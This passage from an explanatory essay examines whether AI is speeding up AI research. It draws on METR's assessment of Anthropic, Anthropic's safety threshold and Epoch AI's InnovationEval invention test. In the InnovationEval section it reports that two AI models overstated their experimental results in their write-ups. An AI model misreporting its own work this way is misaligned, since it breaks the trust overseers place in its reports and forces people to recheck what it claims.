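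| Value of one more index point | Required share if only capability improves | Required share if AI workers also get cheaper to run |
|---|---|---|
| As good as 15% more AI workers | over 100% | 51% |
| As good as 30% more AI workers | 51% | 34% |

With replication, a company would have to devote between a third and half of its research spending to AI workers. That share is large but much easier to reach than those in the first column, where acceleration is impossible in one case.

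No company publishes its inference share. The closest available figure is from OpenAI's July 2026 launch of GPT-5.6, quoted by Cunningham and colleagues. OpenAI said that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold over the previous six months, which is about one doubling every four weeks. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. It could have risen from 0.01% to 1%, which would hardly matter, or from 0.5% to 50%, which would suggest that AI workers had become a main input to research. The figure also covers only coding, and it is a share of compute rather than of all research spending, which includes salaries.

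The growth complicates the estimate of r. If AI workers were already a sizable input, research effort was growing much faster than threefold a year. The same algorithmic progress would then imply lower returns, unless progress had also sped up. The method also assumes steady growth, so it fits poorly when an input grows 100-fold in six months.

Additional copies may stop being useful even when spending is high. In a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues report, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that many programmers compete to train faster. Human contributors need about $2,500 of labor for each 1% improvement. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but nearly stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars. This result comes from a single run on one task. If it holds more widely, AI workers quickly use up the easy discoveries,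 and the replication loop is weak however many copies a company can afford.

### Narrow and broad capability

In the explosion conditions of earlier models, AI workers are equally able in research and in other jobs, apart from the share of tasks they do. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capability an AI system needs to improve algorithms from the broad capability it needs to produce economic output. Only narrow capability appears in the condition for faster algorithmic progress, so research could accelerate while output did not.

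How fast broad capability grows depends on how much of each algorithmic improvement carries over to it. Suppose that for each 1% rise in A, the narrow loop raises A's growth rate by 0.2%, but the carry-over to broad capability falls by 0.3%. When A has risen a thousandfold, algorithms improve four times as fast as at the start, but broad capability grows at half its initial rate. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the carry-over might fall if practical work needed data that better algorithms could not supply.

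Acceleration could be temporary even within AI research, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. A developer might use AI workers to improve one part of its software, such as the programs that run models efficiently, while another part improved only slowly. If each part accounted for half of the total computation, eliminating one part's share would only double overall efficiency. Some parts also have little room to improve. A program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as fast.

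They expect AI to help most where a computer can easily check the result. METR's capability update of November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), includes tasks without such a check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress on checkable tasks is still exponential, but models do less well when a task calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. The newest models were nevertheless "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. OpenAI likewise reported that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original, more easily checked tasks.

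Designing an evaluation is AI research, so the boundary between narrow and broad capability falls within research as well as between research and the rest of the economy. If finding better algorithms requires good judgment, the narrow loop could stall for the same reasons as economic output.

Results were similar for ordinary office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye graded models on work Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average by the standards Epoch AI applies to people. Someone still has to find and correct what is missing, so a score of 65% does not mean a company could do without 65% of its staff.

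### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Estimates of the loop's strength rely on limited public data. AI companies have fuller records, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's. From August to October, METR staff examined benchmark results, training compute, staff numbers and AI use at Anthropic, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

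The main measurement of how fast Anthropic's models are improving uses the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

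*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not contribute to the faster progress. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If AI supplied 80% of the additional 0.9, it raised the rate of progress about 1.7-fold, the same figure the AI Futures Project used in its forecasts. Readers cannot check METR's 80% judgment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the information could accelerate other developers.

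New training methods are one rival explanation. By April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. We cannot tell from an index whether AI workers or people invented the method behind a jump in scores.

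Even if AI caused the whole speed-up, we could not tell from a doubling whether the loop's strength is above 1, because a weaker loop also speeds up progress. If staff and chips keep growing at their old rates, a loop of strength x below 1 eventually multiplies the growth of capability by 1/(1−x). A strength of 0.5 doubles it and a strength of 0.6 raises it 2.5-fold, after which the pace stays constant. With a strength above 1, the pace would also double but then keep rising. METR's figure of 1.9 is therefore compatible with a loop of about 0.5 that has had nearly its full effect, and with a much stronger loop that has only begun to have an effect. We could tell them apart by watching whether the pace kept rising without faster growth in staff or chips.

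The assessment also concerns narrow capability. METR is uncertain how benchmark scores on well-specified tasks relate to wider usefulness, and scores on Anthropic's benchmarks are approaching the maximum.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which either observed or expected acceleration can meet. In its public risk report for August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version, which METR read, was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the version's indicators.

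The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these measurements. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold, though it agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on its observations of current models. The statement is therefore partly a forecast. It shows that the company expects AI to speed up its research substantially, but it contains no estimate of u or the inference share and does not separate the contribution of additional copies from that of more capable models.

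### Epoch AI's test of invention

Epoch AI tested whether AI systems can invent a training method by themselves, which is harder than making human researchers faster. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, InnovationEval. It measures how much of the improvement from a technique invented by human researchers the models can achieve with an idea of their own. The technique comes from a recent paper that the models have never seen. The first one used was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which an AI system learns from its earlier mistakes.

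The models ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. A company that relied on such reports would need people to check them, which would reduce its savings.

This is a demanding standard because human researchers publish the ideas that work, and many other teams with the same budget would presumably have found nothing as good. The test also covers only one technique, so it cannot show whether the models lack inventiveness in general or merely missed this idea. It does not measure how much the models would have helped a human team. Models did better in *TasteVal*, where they had to get good results on a given task instead of inventing a new method.

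METR's findings at Anthropic are similar. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, though researchers there saw "signs of life". Anthropic had still roughly doubled its pace. In the growth models' terms, the automated share of research was below 1, and people still supplied some of the most valuable ideas. Epoch AI also tested two newer AI models, which came closer to the human result. But both already knew of the method, so their scores don't show whether they reinvented it or remembered it.
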